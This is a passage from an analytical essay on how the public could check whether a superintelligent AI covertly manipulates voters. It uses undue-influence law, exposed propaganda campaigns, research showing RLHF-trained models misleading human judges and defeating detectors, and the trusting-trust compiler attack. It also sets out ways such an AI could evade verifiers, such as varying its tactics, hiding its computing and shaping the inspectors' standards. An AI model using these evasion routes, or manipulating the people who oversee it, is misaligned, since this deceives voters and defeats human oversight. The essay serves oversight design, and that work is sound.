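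The doctrine is harder to apply to a referendum than to a gift. Miss Allcard was a single donor who made her gifts on known dates, whereas a referendum has millions of voters, only some of them influenced, and a secret ballot hides how each one voted. A court could not use the presumption to determine whether undue influence caused enough of the 30-point rise to change the result, so it would still need estimates from experiments or panels. Drafters could instead treat the public as a single party and ask only whether the campaign met agreed conditions, regardless of its effect on the count. This test would be simpler, but it would sometimes overturn a result that the breach had not changed.

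Voters may have freely accepted the agreement in its first year, but on Bowen's reasoning that would not show that they were free in the tenth. Miss Allcard's delay counted against her because she had left the sisterhood. It would be unfair to hold silence against voters who still depend on the AI. Drafters might therefore set a fixed period for challenges that starts only after the AI has stopped discussing politics. If voters still supported the agreement after several months without the AI's advice, the AI could fairly say that they had accepted it, although lasting manipulation could produce the same result.

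The procedure for wives' guarantees may be the easiest part to copy. Before any vote on the listed decisions, each voter could attend a meeting without the AI. A human adviser would explain which powers the proposal would transfer, what could go wrong, whether people could reverse it and what mistakes the AI had made. The AI would have to supply the facts beforehand, and the vote would not go ahead if it refused. The nurse would have learned at such a meeting about the 9,000 people who wrongly lost their benefits. Individual half-hour meetings for 30 million voters would take 15 million hours, or a year's work for 10,000 advisers working 1,500 hours each. Meeting voters in groups of ten would require only 1,000 advisers.

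Lord Nicholls was willing to let one solicitor act for both sides, but drafters should not copy this. The advisers should have no obligations to the AI, and ideally they would not use it to prepare. After ten years it might be difficult to find enough people whom the AI had not also influenced. Miss Allcard's case does not help with this problem, because Miss Skinner had no control over anyone outside the sisterhood.

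## How covert persuasion campaigns came to light

Miss Allcard always knew who had influenced her. When the persuader is hidden, people don't know whom to sue or even that they have reason to, so someone first has to discover the campaign. Governments and companies have secretly tried to shape public opinion many times, and the campaigns that came to light offer some evidence about how such efforts are discovered. All of them depended on people who drew salaries, filed forms and sometimes talked, whereas a superintelligent AI might need very few people.

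### The Congress for Cultural Freedom

The CIA secretly created the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which began at a meeting of intellectuals in Berlin in June 1950, and supplied most of its budget. The Congress aimed to convince non-Communist left-wing writers and scholars that Communism stifled art and thought. By 1960 it had committees in 19 countries and links to 16 journals, including *Encounter*. *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999) was a classified history of the Congress for CIA staff, which the agency released in 2025 with some passages removed.

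The journals contained little crude American propaganda. Michael Josselson, the CIA agent who ran the Paris office, let the Congress criticise the United States. In 1953 it asked President Eisenhower to spare Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom a court had sentenced to death for passing atomic secrets to Moscow. Josselson thought such statements did no harm and made the Congress look independent. An AI could likewise publish some criticism of itself.

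Many people in the Congress's circle suspected where the money came from. The CIA's history quotes Walter Laqueur, who co-edited one of the Congress's journals, saying he did not know, "nor did I try very hard to find out". Norman Podhoretz, who hoped to become an editor of *Encounter*, had heard the rumours but thought they were a romantic fantasy. He also saw no point in asking, since anyone who knew the truth would have had to deny it. Three members of the American branch did write to the head of the Farfield Foundation, the Congress's official patron, but he told them nothing.

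The proof came from tax records. The CIA gave money to dummy foundations, which passed it to genuine ones, which passed it to the groups the agency wanted to support. In 1964 Wright Patman, a Texas congressman investigating tax-exempt foundations, learned from the tax authorities that the J. M. Kaplan Fund had passed on CIA money. According to the CIA's history, he asked the agency for a briefing, and its representative promised further details that never arrived. At the end of August he named the fund in open session, along with eight others that had given it money.

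The agency then discovered that some of the genuine foundations had filled in their tax forms incorrectly, so anyone who checked the public files could see which of the eight had paid them. The agency's general counsel had warned of exposure in 1962, but the office that managed the funding thought he was exaggerating. In October 1966 an internal study concluded that the grants were so large and distinctive that someone could trace all the others from any one of them.

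By then *Ramparts*, a small left-wing magazine, was also tracing the CIA's funding. A former staff member of the National Student Association, which the CIA also funded, had told the magazine about the agency's role. Its reporters found that a foundation called Rabb had received $6,000 from one of Patman's eight foundations in 1964 and had given the association $6,000 in the same year. Rabb had also received $15,000 from another suspicious foundation and soon afterwards gave $15,000 to Farfield.

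*Ramparts* published the story in February 1967, and within a week other reporters had exposed dozens of organisations. Kempton (1967) compared this to a spy story in which one broken cover gives away all the others. In May, former CIA official Thomas Braden proudly confirmed in a magazine article that the agency had placed agents in the Congress and at *Encounter*.

The evidence had been available before 1967, but few people had put it together. The *New York Times* had linked the Congress for Cultural Freedom to the CIA in April 1966, but several famous supporters publicly vouched for its independence and it carried on. Time's *Pandora's Cashbox* called the outrage of 1967 belated, because Patman had described the CIA's method in the U.S. Congress two and a half years earlier.

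### Britain's Information Research Department

Britain's Foreign Office set up the Information Research Department in 1948 to counter Soviet propaganda. It closed the department in 1977, and the public learned of it in January 1978. *The Guardian* published the story two days before *The Observer*, according to the Dublin Review of Books.

*The Observer*'s reporters had obtained official documents and the accounts of a small publisher called Ampersand. In *How the FO waged secret propaganda war in Britain*, Fletcher, Brock and Kelly (1978) report that the Foreign Office department used Ampersand to produce and buy anti-Communist books, some of which reached British schools and libraries. The accounts for 1967 to 1976 showed £89,670 in "reimbursement" of expenses, and a director of the firm confirmed that the department had paid it. The managing director of Bodley Head, a respected publisher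 that had issued many of the books, said he had not known about the connection, so he could not have leaked it.

Moscow had probably known for almost 30 years, because one of the department's early employees, the diplomat Guy Burgess, was a Soviet spy. British readers learned nothing from this, because a rival that uncovers a secret may prefer to keep it. If another company's AI caught the AI the public uses manipulating voters, it might also keep the secret and use it to bargain.

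The revelations of 1978 were also incomplete. Christopher Mayhew, the former minister who had created the department, said that it dealt in "true facts". A few days later, a government minister gave Parliament a similarly mild description, saying that the department had written background papers for British missions abroad and sent copies to some journalists at home (Hansard, 1978).

Cormac's *UK “Black” Productions* uses files that the government released in 2019 and 2020 to reconstruct about 350 operations between 1951 and 1975 in which the department forged documents or invented organisations. Some were meant to inflame racial or religious tension, and a few encouraged violence. More files are still emerging, and Progressive International's *Black Propaganda* (2026) reports that the unit responsible also secretly controlled several news agencies.

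Cormac found that most of the factual claims in the forgeries were accurate. The main deception was usually about who was speaking. A leaflet criticising Soviet policy in Africa would carry more weight if it seemed to come from an African liberation movement than from the British Foreign Office. A fact-checker who examined only the claims would often have passed the forgeries, and would often have passed the transcript of the nurse's conversation too.

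Targets sometimes recognised a forgery but blamed the wrong country. In 1962 the department forged a booklet from a pro-Soviet students' union and gave it subtle signs of Chinese origin, so that anyone who recognised the forgery would suspect China. Often the department didn't need such tricks, because the Soviets blamed the CIA anyway. In the referendum case, a verifier who discovered a manipulative campaign might similarly punish the wrong party, or the AI might use the discovery to frame one of its opponents.

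Spotting a forgery did not always protect its target either. In 1974 the department forged a statement by the World Peace Council, a pro-Soviet body, about the dissident writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. The council, which had avoided the subject, issued a denial that reached more people than the forgery and drew attention to the council's silence.

### Other routes to exposure

Other campaigns came to light in quite different ways.

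| Campaign | How long it stayed hidden | What first exposed it | Had its targets noticed? | Did anyone measure its effect on opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA funding of the Congress for Cultural Freedom | About 16 years | Money trail | Many had heard rumours | No |
| Information Research Department | 30 years; the forgeries up to 68 | Documents and a publisher's accounts; later, declassified files | Some spotted forgeries but blamed others | No |
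| Tobacco industry's campaign of doubt | About 40 years before the main documents emerged | Leaked documents, then court-ordered disclosure | Critics had long accused the companies | Not separately from advertising and addiction |
| Internet Research Agency's American campaign | 1 to 3 years | Insiders and journalists, then platform records | Mostly not | Yes, on Twitter |
| University of Zurich's comments on Reddit | About 5 months | Self-disclosure | Apparently not | Yes, by the researchers |
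| PRISONBREAK, aimed at Iranians | About 9 months of main activity | Technical traces | Some people questioned individual videos | No |

The tobacco companies kept the most revealing evidence in their own files. From 1954 they publicly promised to support research into smoking and health, while working for decades to make the link with cancer look unproven. A Brown & Williamson executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product." In 1994 someone anonymously mailed thousands of pages of the company's papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor in California, and lawsuits later forced the industry to release millions more.

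The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government, paid staff to pose as ordinary Americans online. Lyudmila Savchuk took a job there and told journalists about it in 2015. Facebook did not confirm until September 2017 that accounts probably run from Russia had bought thousands of political advertisements.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some of the accounts falsely claimed experiences such as being a rape victim. The researchers themselves disclosed the campaign to the forum's moderators afterwards, and the moderators made it public in April. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that no user had raised the concern that AI might have written the comments.

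In October 2025, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, gave the name PRISONBREAK to a network of more than 50 X accounts that posed as Iranians and used AI-generated material to encourage an uprising. Citizen Lab thought the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor, though it could not prove this. One clue was that the network posted an apparently AI-made video of an air strike on a Tehran prison so soon after the real strike began that someone had probably prepared it in advance.

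### Leaks and suspicions

Some covert persuasion campaigns leaked before their targets noticed anything. Employees of the Internet Research Agency talked before most Americans had heard of it, and British readers of the Information Research Department's books noticed nothing before the department's work leaked. The Zurich case fits this pattern only if a planned disclosure counts as a leak.

The Congress for Cultural Freedom is a counterexample, because its writers were exchanging rumours about the CIA years before Patman spoke. Doctors and campaigners had also accused the tobacco companies of misleading people long before 1994. In both cases, outsiders needed internal records to prove their suspicions. PRISONBREAK is also a counterexample, because outside researchers found it without a leak.

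The cases better support the narrower claim that proof usually comes from the organisations involved, even when other people are the first to suspect them. Much of that proof came from routine records that the people running the campaigns did not fully control. The foundations filled in forms for the tax authorities, and Ampersand kept accounts for its auditors.

Suspicion also protected people less than one might expect. Podhoretz later wrote that if someone had told him the truth about *Encounter*, he might still have taken the job. He liked the magazine and shared its aims. Voters pleased with their hospitals might likewise hear rumours about the AI and decide not to look into them.

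### Campaigns nobody found

The six campaigns stayed hidden for about 15 years on average, but we can infer almost nothing from that average about how long a typical campaign stays hidden, because it includes only campaigns that were exposed. Suppose governments and companies ran 100 campaigns, of which 10 came to light after an average of 15 years and 90 never did. A historian would see the same 10 cases and the same average if the other 90 had never existed. So a verifier who had searched for 15 years and found nothing could not use the average to conclude that the AI was not manipulating people.

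The time to exposure in the table also falls from decades for the older campaigns to months for the newest, partly because recent campaigns that will take longer to expose are not in it yet. A campaign that began in 2024 can appear in a table made in 2026 only if somebody exposed it within two years, whereas one that began in 1954 had more than 70 years to come out. If a government started ten AI-assisted campaigns in 2024 and has kept nine secret, only the tenth can be in the table.

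Known campaigns are probably also more careless than unknown ones. Warner writes that CIA officers came to accept the risk of exposure as routine, and that this made them complacent. If the CIA had used better-disguised foundations, it might have left no trail for *Ramparts* to follow. So we can't assume that a superintelligent AI would make the mistakes that exposed these campaigns.

Even a famous exposure can be partial. The Information Research Department was exposed in 1978, but for the next 41 years a historian could have known that and still known little about its 350 forgeries. Similarly, a verifier who caught the AI slanting the news might stop looking before finding what it said to tired nurses.

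### A proven campaign with no proven effect

The evidence that the Internet Research Agency tried to influence Americans is overwhelming. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tried to find out whether it changed Americans' minds. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again before the November election, and collected posts from the accounts these people followed, so they could compare changes in each person's views with the number of Russian posts in that person's feed.

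Eady and colleagues estimate that posts from the Russian accounts could have reached 32 million Americans on Twitter in the eight months before the election, but 1 per cent of the people in the study accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. Strong Republicans, who mostly supported Donald Trump already, had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

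People with more exposure did not move towards Trump's positions on eight policy issues, see the candidates as further apart, or become more likely to vote for him. The estimated change in support for Trump was −0.18 percentage points (90 per cent interval −1.15 to +0.78).

A study can fail to find an effect because it was too small, so Eady and colleagues also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and polarisation, they could rule out any relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That limit is useful but not very strict. If opinions about the AI had a standard deviation of 30 points, as in the earlier sample-size calculation, 0.2 standard deviations would be 6 points, more than enough to swing a close referendum.

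The possible effect on votes is more tightly limited. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, almost exactly the highest estimate in the interval, but only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If that estimate were true and non-users were unaffected, the posts would have shifted the whole electorate's vote by about 0.16 points. On this evidence, the Twitter posts are unlikely to have decided the election.

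The study has important gaps. Nobody randomly assigned people to see Russian posts, so heavily exposed users may have differed from others in ways that hid an effect. People may also have scrolled past posts in their feeds, so the study measured only potential exposure. It covers neither Facebook nor the theft and publication of politicians' emails. Eady and colleagues add that a campaign may work indirectly, by provoking a public argument about the interference. Americans who never saw a Russian post might have lost some trust in elections because of news coverage of the interference.

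There is hardly any evidence about the effects of the older campaigns. *Origins of the Congress of Cultural Freedom, 1949-50* (Warner, 1995) notes that many people consider the Congress one of the CIA's more effective operations. The CIA's history calls it a success partly because few serious observers in 1967 still believed that Communism had advanced culture, but they might have abandoned that belief anyway, for instance after the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956.

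Officials at the Information Research Department eventually admitted that they could not measure their effectiveness either. According to Cormac, only about 10 per cent of the department's forgeries drew any recorded reaction in the press. One official claimed to know from experience that the forgeries "quite often do damage". That may have been true of some, but he also had an interest in defending his department.

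The Zurich researchers had the most direct measure of persuasion, because users of the forum award a mark called a delta to anyone who changes their view. In their draft, the AI's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did. They withdrew the paper after the outcry, so it never went through peer review, and a delta does not show how long a change of mind lasted. They probably had the best measurements because they were running an experiment. An AI trying to win a referendum would also want to know which messages worked, and its measurements could be the best evidence anyone ever had of their effect, so a verifier should look for those measurements as well as the messages.

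### Traces a superintelligent AI might leave

A superintelligent AI could avoid most of the mistakes that exposed these campaigns. It could write everything itself instead of paying writers through foundations. It would not need to send memos, except perhaps between copies of itself. It would also have no employee like Savchuk and no retired official like Braden who wanted to boast.

The AI would still need computing power, so verifiers could trace that instead of money. If the agreement required the AI to account for its computing, a verifier could look for work that served no declared purpose, much as the *Ramparts* reporters traced grants back to foundations with no visible source of income. But an AI advising a hospital already has a good reason to study patients and talk to them, and planning a manipulative remark might use too little extra computing to stand out from this legitimate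 work.

Server records are more promising, particularly when someone outside the campaign keeps them. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that an influence operation, probably from China, had used ChatGPT to write social media comments and to draft staff performance reviews describing the operation, which in effect gave OpenAI its internal records. A superintelligent AI would be unlikely to be so careless, but it could not deliver a message to millions of people without using networks, phones and data centres.

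The best records for a verifier might be ones that nobody thinks of as evidence, like the foundations' tax forms. Suppose the hospital keeps its own staff rota and a phone company records when the AI contacts each customer. Neither record mentions politics, but combined with the nurses' diaries of what the AI discussed, they could show that it raised the referendum mostly at the end of night shifts. To hide the pattern, the AI would have to alter several sets of records or give up the timing that made its method work. This protection depends on the AI not also running the rota and the phone network.

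The scale of a campaign could also expose the AI. To gain 30 percentage points in a country of 30 million voters, it would have to change 9 million minds. Even if it reached most of these people through friends or newspapers, it would need to act in many places, and repeated actions tend to form patterns. The CIA's grants were individually plausible but conspicuous as a group. An AI that knew this could vary its methods from person to person, though it might then have to give up some of its most effective techniques.

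A superintelligent AI might still want human accomplices, for instance to speak at public meetings or vote in parliament. Those who knew what they were doing could confess, and the agreement could offer them immunity and a reward. But most people who helped the CIA's campaigns did not know it. The AI could likewise find sincere supporters and quietly make them more prominent, and they would have nothing to confess.

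Other AI systems might take the place of defectors. One from a different developer could examine the records and report that the public's AI had been selecting facts to suit each voter. If the two systems disagreed, humans would know where to look, though not which system was right. Copies of the same AI would be much less likely to inform on one another, because they would probably have the same aims.

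The Information Research Department's forgeries became public because the government had kept the files and eventually released them. As late as 1996, according to Cormac, a former senior official of the department was still calling accusations of such work false. Readers of the forgeries had to wait more than 40 years for those files, by which time many of the governments the department had tried to influence no longer existed. As a further precaution, the independent archive of the AI's conversations proposed earlier could also open to researchers on fixed dates, whether or not anyone suspected wrongdoing. In the referendum case, the first opening would have to come well before the vote.

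## When the verifiers may themselves be manipulated

An archive of the AI's conversations is only as useful as the judgement of the people who read it. Suppose an inspector spends a year in the archive before the referendum and reports that the AI kept its promise. The AI has advised her for ten years, so it may have shaped her judgement. A review board could examine her work, but the AI has also advised the board, and a court that examined the board would face the same doubt. Philosophers call this a regress, because every check relies on somebody's judgement, and that judgement needs its own check, without end.

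Auditors and appeal courts also face a regress, but they usually stop after two or three steps without much worry, because a company that bribes its accountant has probably not bribed the appeal judges. But an AI that talks to everyone might compromise the inspector, the board and the court in the same way. Under this common-cause corruption, the supposedly independent verifiers would all be subject to one influence, and the extra steps would add nothing.

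### Three ways a verifier can fail

An inspector might be wrong about the facts. For example, she might believe that the AI restored the 9,000 stopped benefits within a week, when it took eight months. This is the easiest kind of error to correct, because bank records would show when the payments resumed.

She might instead know every fact about the nurse's case and no longer see anything wrong with it. Ten years earlier, she would have called it manipulation to bring up a vote with someone coming off a night shift, but now she calls it good timing. Her standards have changed, and bank records can't show whether that is because she learned something or because the AI wore her down.

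Inspectors with accurate beliefs and unchanged standards could still fail because they depend on the AI's help. If 30 million voters each have one conversation a day with the AI, and each inspector can read 200 a day, 1,000 inspectors could read only 1 conversation in 150. They would need software to choose which ones to read. If the AI supplied that software, the inspectors might honestly judge a selection that left out everything incriminating.

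Wei Dai, who questioned Christiano about manipulation in conversations on morality, has written about such weaknesses as "human safety problems". In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai asks how to prevent even "aligned" AIs, which try to do what people want, from unintentionally corrupting human values. Machine-learning systems often fail on adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause mistakes) and in situations unlike their training, and Dai sees no reason to think human values are free of similar problems. A wiki entry, *Human safety problem*, quotes a comparison of a human to a badly designed AI that is full of security holes and has only passed tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

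The analogy doesn't show how easily people's values break down. But if Dai is right, an honest AI could change an inspector's standards by accident, by giving her situations that no human has had to judge before. Evidence that the AI meant well would then not be enough to show that her judgement was sound. More reflection might not protect her either, since a long series of plausible arguments can lead people to accept things their gut feelings would have rejected. But she could not simply rely on gut feelings, because they are also the source of many prejudices.

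### Judges who got worse at judging

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model to win human approval affects human judges. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers typically collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. This method can reward wrong answers, because people give high ratings to answers that look correct to them.

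In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

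Wen and colleagues trained one version of the reading model using people's judgements of similar arguments, and another using general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. For programming, they replaced human ratings with a stand-in that rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because the students tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

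| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

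After training, evaluators approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. In the first version of the reading task, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. The evaluators put in as much effort as before, since they still used their full three minutes on the reading task, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. The trained reading model was better at inventing convincing statistics and keeping its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote hard-to-read programs that passed the tests the evaluators tried.

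Replacing the evaluators would probably not have helped much. The models had trained on earlier ratings or on the stand-in, not on these evaluators' judgements. Even so, 71 to 90 per cent of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the models were trained. The models had apparently learned to exploit weaknesses that many people share.

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the problem with a detector that reads the numbers inside a model. A similar detector had scored 99.3 out of 100 on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but on Wen and colleagues' model the method did little better than the 50 expected from guessing. A verifier who tested a detector only on deliberately planted manipulation could therefore trust it far too much.

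These were small models, and people with more time or expertise might have resisted them better. Models trained on the true answers misled people far less often, so the approval signal caused the problem, rather than training in general. There is later evidence from larger systems. Users of OpenAI's flattering model in 2025 approved of it at first, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments could hardly tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. Neither case repeats Wen and colleagues' comparison, but both suggest that approval was still a poor guide to accuracy in stronger models.

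Wen and colleagues add that developers who check a few answers themselves could also be misled, as could the researchers and their readers.

### How a second compiler exposes a hidden change

Computer scientists have faced a similar regress. A compiler translates source code, which programmers can read, into the executable code that a machine runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they can use each version to translate the next.

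*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how an attacker could tamper with a program without leaving any trace in its source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, added two instructions to a compiler. One made it translate the login program into a version that accepted a secret password as well as the user's own. The other made it put both instructions back whenever it translated a new version of the compiler. He could then delete them from the source code, and every new compiler would still contain both. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely create themselves.

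If an AI taught an inspectorate's first inspectors to ignore the timing of political messages, they might teach their successors to do the same, and the published rules would still look good.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for Thompson's attack. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have translated its own source code, the test has three steps:

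1. Use an independent compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler, which should behave as the source code specifies, although its executable will usually look different.
2. Use the new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it and the new compiler behave identically, so they should produce identical translations. Thompson's hidden instructions would make the translations differ. Wheeler tried the test on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted one, and it detected the corruption.

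The independent compiler can be slow, and it can even be sabotaged, as long as the sabotage doesn't affect this translation. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to avoid detection, but the defender can choose the second one after the attack. Wheeler suggests using an old compiler, because it is unlikely to contain an attack on a program written later. The defender would need to be sure that nobody had since tampered with the old copy.

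Sources disagree about whether anyone caught Thompson's own attack. Wheeler reports that nobody detected it, but *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, describes a colleague noticing that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. If that account is right, a bug revealed the attack.

Wheeler's test does not remove the regress completely, since someone could ask who checked the independent compiler. He accepts that repeated checks would end either with a compiler that people trust for some other reason or with a loop of compilers used to check one another. He therefore describes a passed test as more like a legal proof than a mathematical one. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mailing-list discussion of the dissertation, Evron (2009) observed that the chain of trust continues beyond the compiler until people take something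 "on blind faith". Wheeler replied that the word "compiler" could reasonably cover many of the other components in that chain.

The test also shows only that the executable matches the source code. Somebody still has to read the source code and decide whether it is acceptable.

A second compiler is useful because there is one exact answer and anyone can make the comparison. Two honest inspectors might disagree about whether the AI manipulated the nurse, so disagreement would not show that either was corrupt. But some of their work has exact answers. Two teams could separately count how often the AI mentioned the referendum between six and eight in the morning, using copies of the archive stored by different organisations. If one team counted 41,000 mentions and the other 2,600, an outsider could see that something was wrong without having a view on manipulation. Comparing counts would help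 detect altered records and biased software, but not altered standards.

### Five verifiers and one common cause

Suppose that five verifiers examine the referendum and the AI has a probability of 0.1 of corrupting each of them. If one honest verifier is enough to raise the alarm, the AI escapes only by corrupting all five. When the corruptions are independent, the probability of this is:

0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

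Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that a single influence corrupts all five, such as search software they share or a belief the AI has spread through the whole country:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.05

The risk is now about 5 per cent, or 5,000 times as high. Adding five more verifiers would reduce the independent part of the risk to 1 in 10 billion but leave the total at about 5 per cent. Cutting the shared risk to 1 per cent would reduce the total to about 1 per cent, so money would be better spent on keeping the verifiers separate than on hiring more.

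Letting any one verifier raise the alarm would also increase false alarms. If each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest AI, at least one of the five will do so about 23 per cent of the time. A lone accusation should therefore start an investigation but not decide its outcome.

Independent work can fail together even when nobody is attacking it. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program, which decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran every program on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if the failures had been independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed together.

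The students were told not to discuss the project, but programs from both universities shared mistakes. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. The experiment tested a method that relies on separately written programs, and supporters of that method criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

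It is also very difficult to prove that verifiers are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Even showing with 95 per cent confidence that all five verifiers fail together less than once in 100,000 cases would require about 300,000 cases without a joint failure. The verifiers could practise on invented cases, but a superintelligent AI might exploit weaknesses that those cases did not test.

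### Possible places to stop

Drafters could decide, before the AI has much influence, where checking will stop. For example, they could have the standards of judgement written in advance and sealed. Before the agreement began, a panel could record its verdicts on 200 short cases, including one like the nurse's. Drafters could store copies in several countries and publish a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the text. In the tenth year, a new panel would judge the same cases without seeing the original verdicts. If the first panel had called the nurse's case manipulation and the new one did not, comparing the verdicts would at least reveal the change.

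The sealed standards might, however, preserve old mistakes. The best objection is that a difference between the panels doesn't show which one is right, since people can legitimately learn over ten years. The sealed verdicts would therefore work better as a reason to demand an explanation than as a binding rule. People influenced by the AI would still have to apply them to cases nobody had foreseen.

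Drafters could instead try to protect the judges by having an isolated panel live without the AI's services, like the unexposed control groups that researchers would struggle to maintain. Panel members might give up good medical care for years and know little about the lives of the people they were judging. They would also have to read what the AI had said, so the evidence could influence them. If the AI expected them to read a transcript, it could write its messages partly for them.

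Rotating panels would be easier to recruit. Choosing new members by lottery every six months would give the AI less time to manipulate them as inspectors, but the panel would keep losing experience. The stronger objection is that the AI would already have advised each new member for years, so rotation does little about an influence that has reached everyone, although it protects against pressure on particular inspectors.

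An older or weaker AI could do some of the checking, much as an old compiler can check a newer one. If its developers had stored its weights safely before the superintelligent AI existed, the superintelligent AI could not have shaped its training. The older AI would be slower and less capable, and someone would have to keep suitable hardware running. More seriously, it might be easy to fool, because it might have to recognise a kind of manipulation that nobody had imagined when it was trained, whereas an old compiler only has to translate one program correctly. It would be safer to use the older AI for counting and searching than for judging whether something is manipulation.

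A rival superintelligent AI might recognise manipulation methods that a weaker one would miss, especially if Christiano is right that spotting manipulation takes about as much sophistication as producing it. But humans would then have to control a second powerful system, which might make a deal with the first AI or exaggerate its faults to take its place. Even if the rival were honest, humans would have to choose between two highly persuasive systems, and the more convincing one might be wrong. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on using AIs to help human evaluators had not tested the methods on subtle, misleading errors. Using AIs from different developers would reduce the risk of shared flaws, but Knight and Leveson's programs shared flaws even though different people had written them.

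Open public dispute would leave no single panel for the AI to capture. Anyone could examine the evidence, publish an objection and respond to others. One person with a checkable fact, such as the real date when the benefits resumed, could reveal a mistake that every official had missed. But this would be slow, it could expose people's private conversations, and political opponents could flood the discussion with false accusations. It would also offer little protection if the AI had shaped the opinions of nearly everyone taking part, because the two sides of an argument might seem independent while sharing the same false assumption.

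### Whether the regress defeats verification

The pessimistic view is that the verifiers' approval would mean nothing if a superintelligent AI could corrupt all of them. They would be as likely to approve of an AI that had manipulated them as of an honest one, so their approval could not help anyone tell the two apart.

Others would reply that this objection would also rule out science and history. Scientists rely on instruments that other people have calibrated, and historians rely on documents that someone may have forged. Nobody stops doing science because each check rests on something unchecked. On his website, *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler argues that everyone in the modern world has to trust others, and that the serious problem is having no practical way to check independently what one trusts.

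The disagreement is partly about a number. Let c be the probability that a manipulative AI gets all five verifiers to approve. Suppose that the five always approve of an honest AI, and that people initially think honesty and manipulation equally likely. After unanimous approval, the probability of manipulation is:

c ÷ (1 + c)

If c is 5 per cent, approval lowers the probability of manipulation from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. If c is 50 per cent, the probability falls only to 33 per cent. If c is 100 per cent, it stays at 50 per cent, as the pessimists say.

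The comparison with ordinary science is therefore reassuring only if c is fairly low. Physicists do not usually have to worry that what they measure has studied them in order to deceive them. The AI might also influence people's estimate of c, and an AI that wanted to seem harmless would have reason to persuade them that c was low.

However, the pessimistic argument assumes that the AI has already reached everyone. At the start of the agreement, people could choose the verifiers, seal the standards and store the older AI before the superintelligent AI had that chance. They could also estimate c then, though they might badly underestimate a system unlike any they had met. A finding against the AI could be informative even if approval was not, because a manipulative AI would normally want its verifiers to approve. The main exception would be if someone else, such as a rival AI, had fabricated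 the finding.

Approval would probably become weaker evidence as the AI's influence spread. If c rose from 5 per cent in the first year to 50 per cent in the tenth, the same unanimous report would leave a 33 per cent chance of manipulation instead of 5 per cent. In the referendum case, drafters could let the tenth-year vote widen the AI's authority only for a fixed term, after which the old limits would return unless people voted again.
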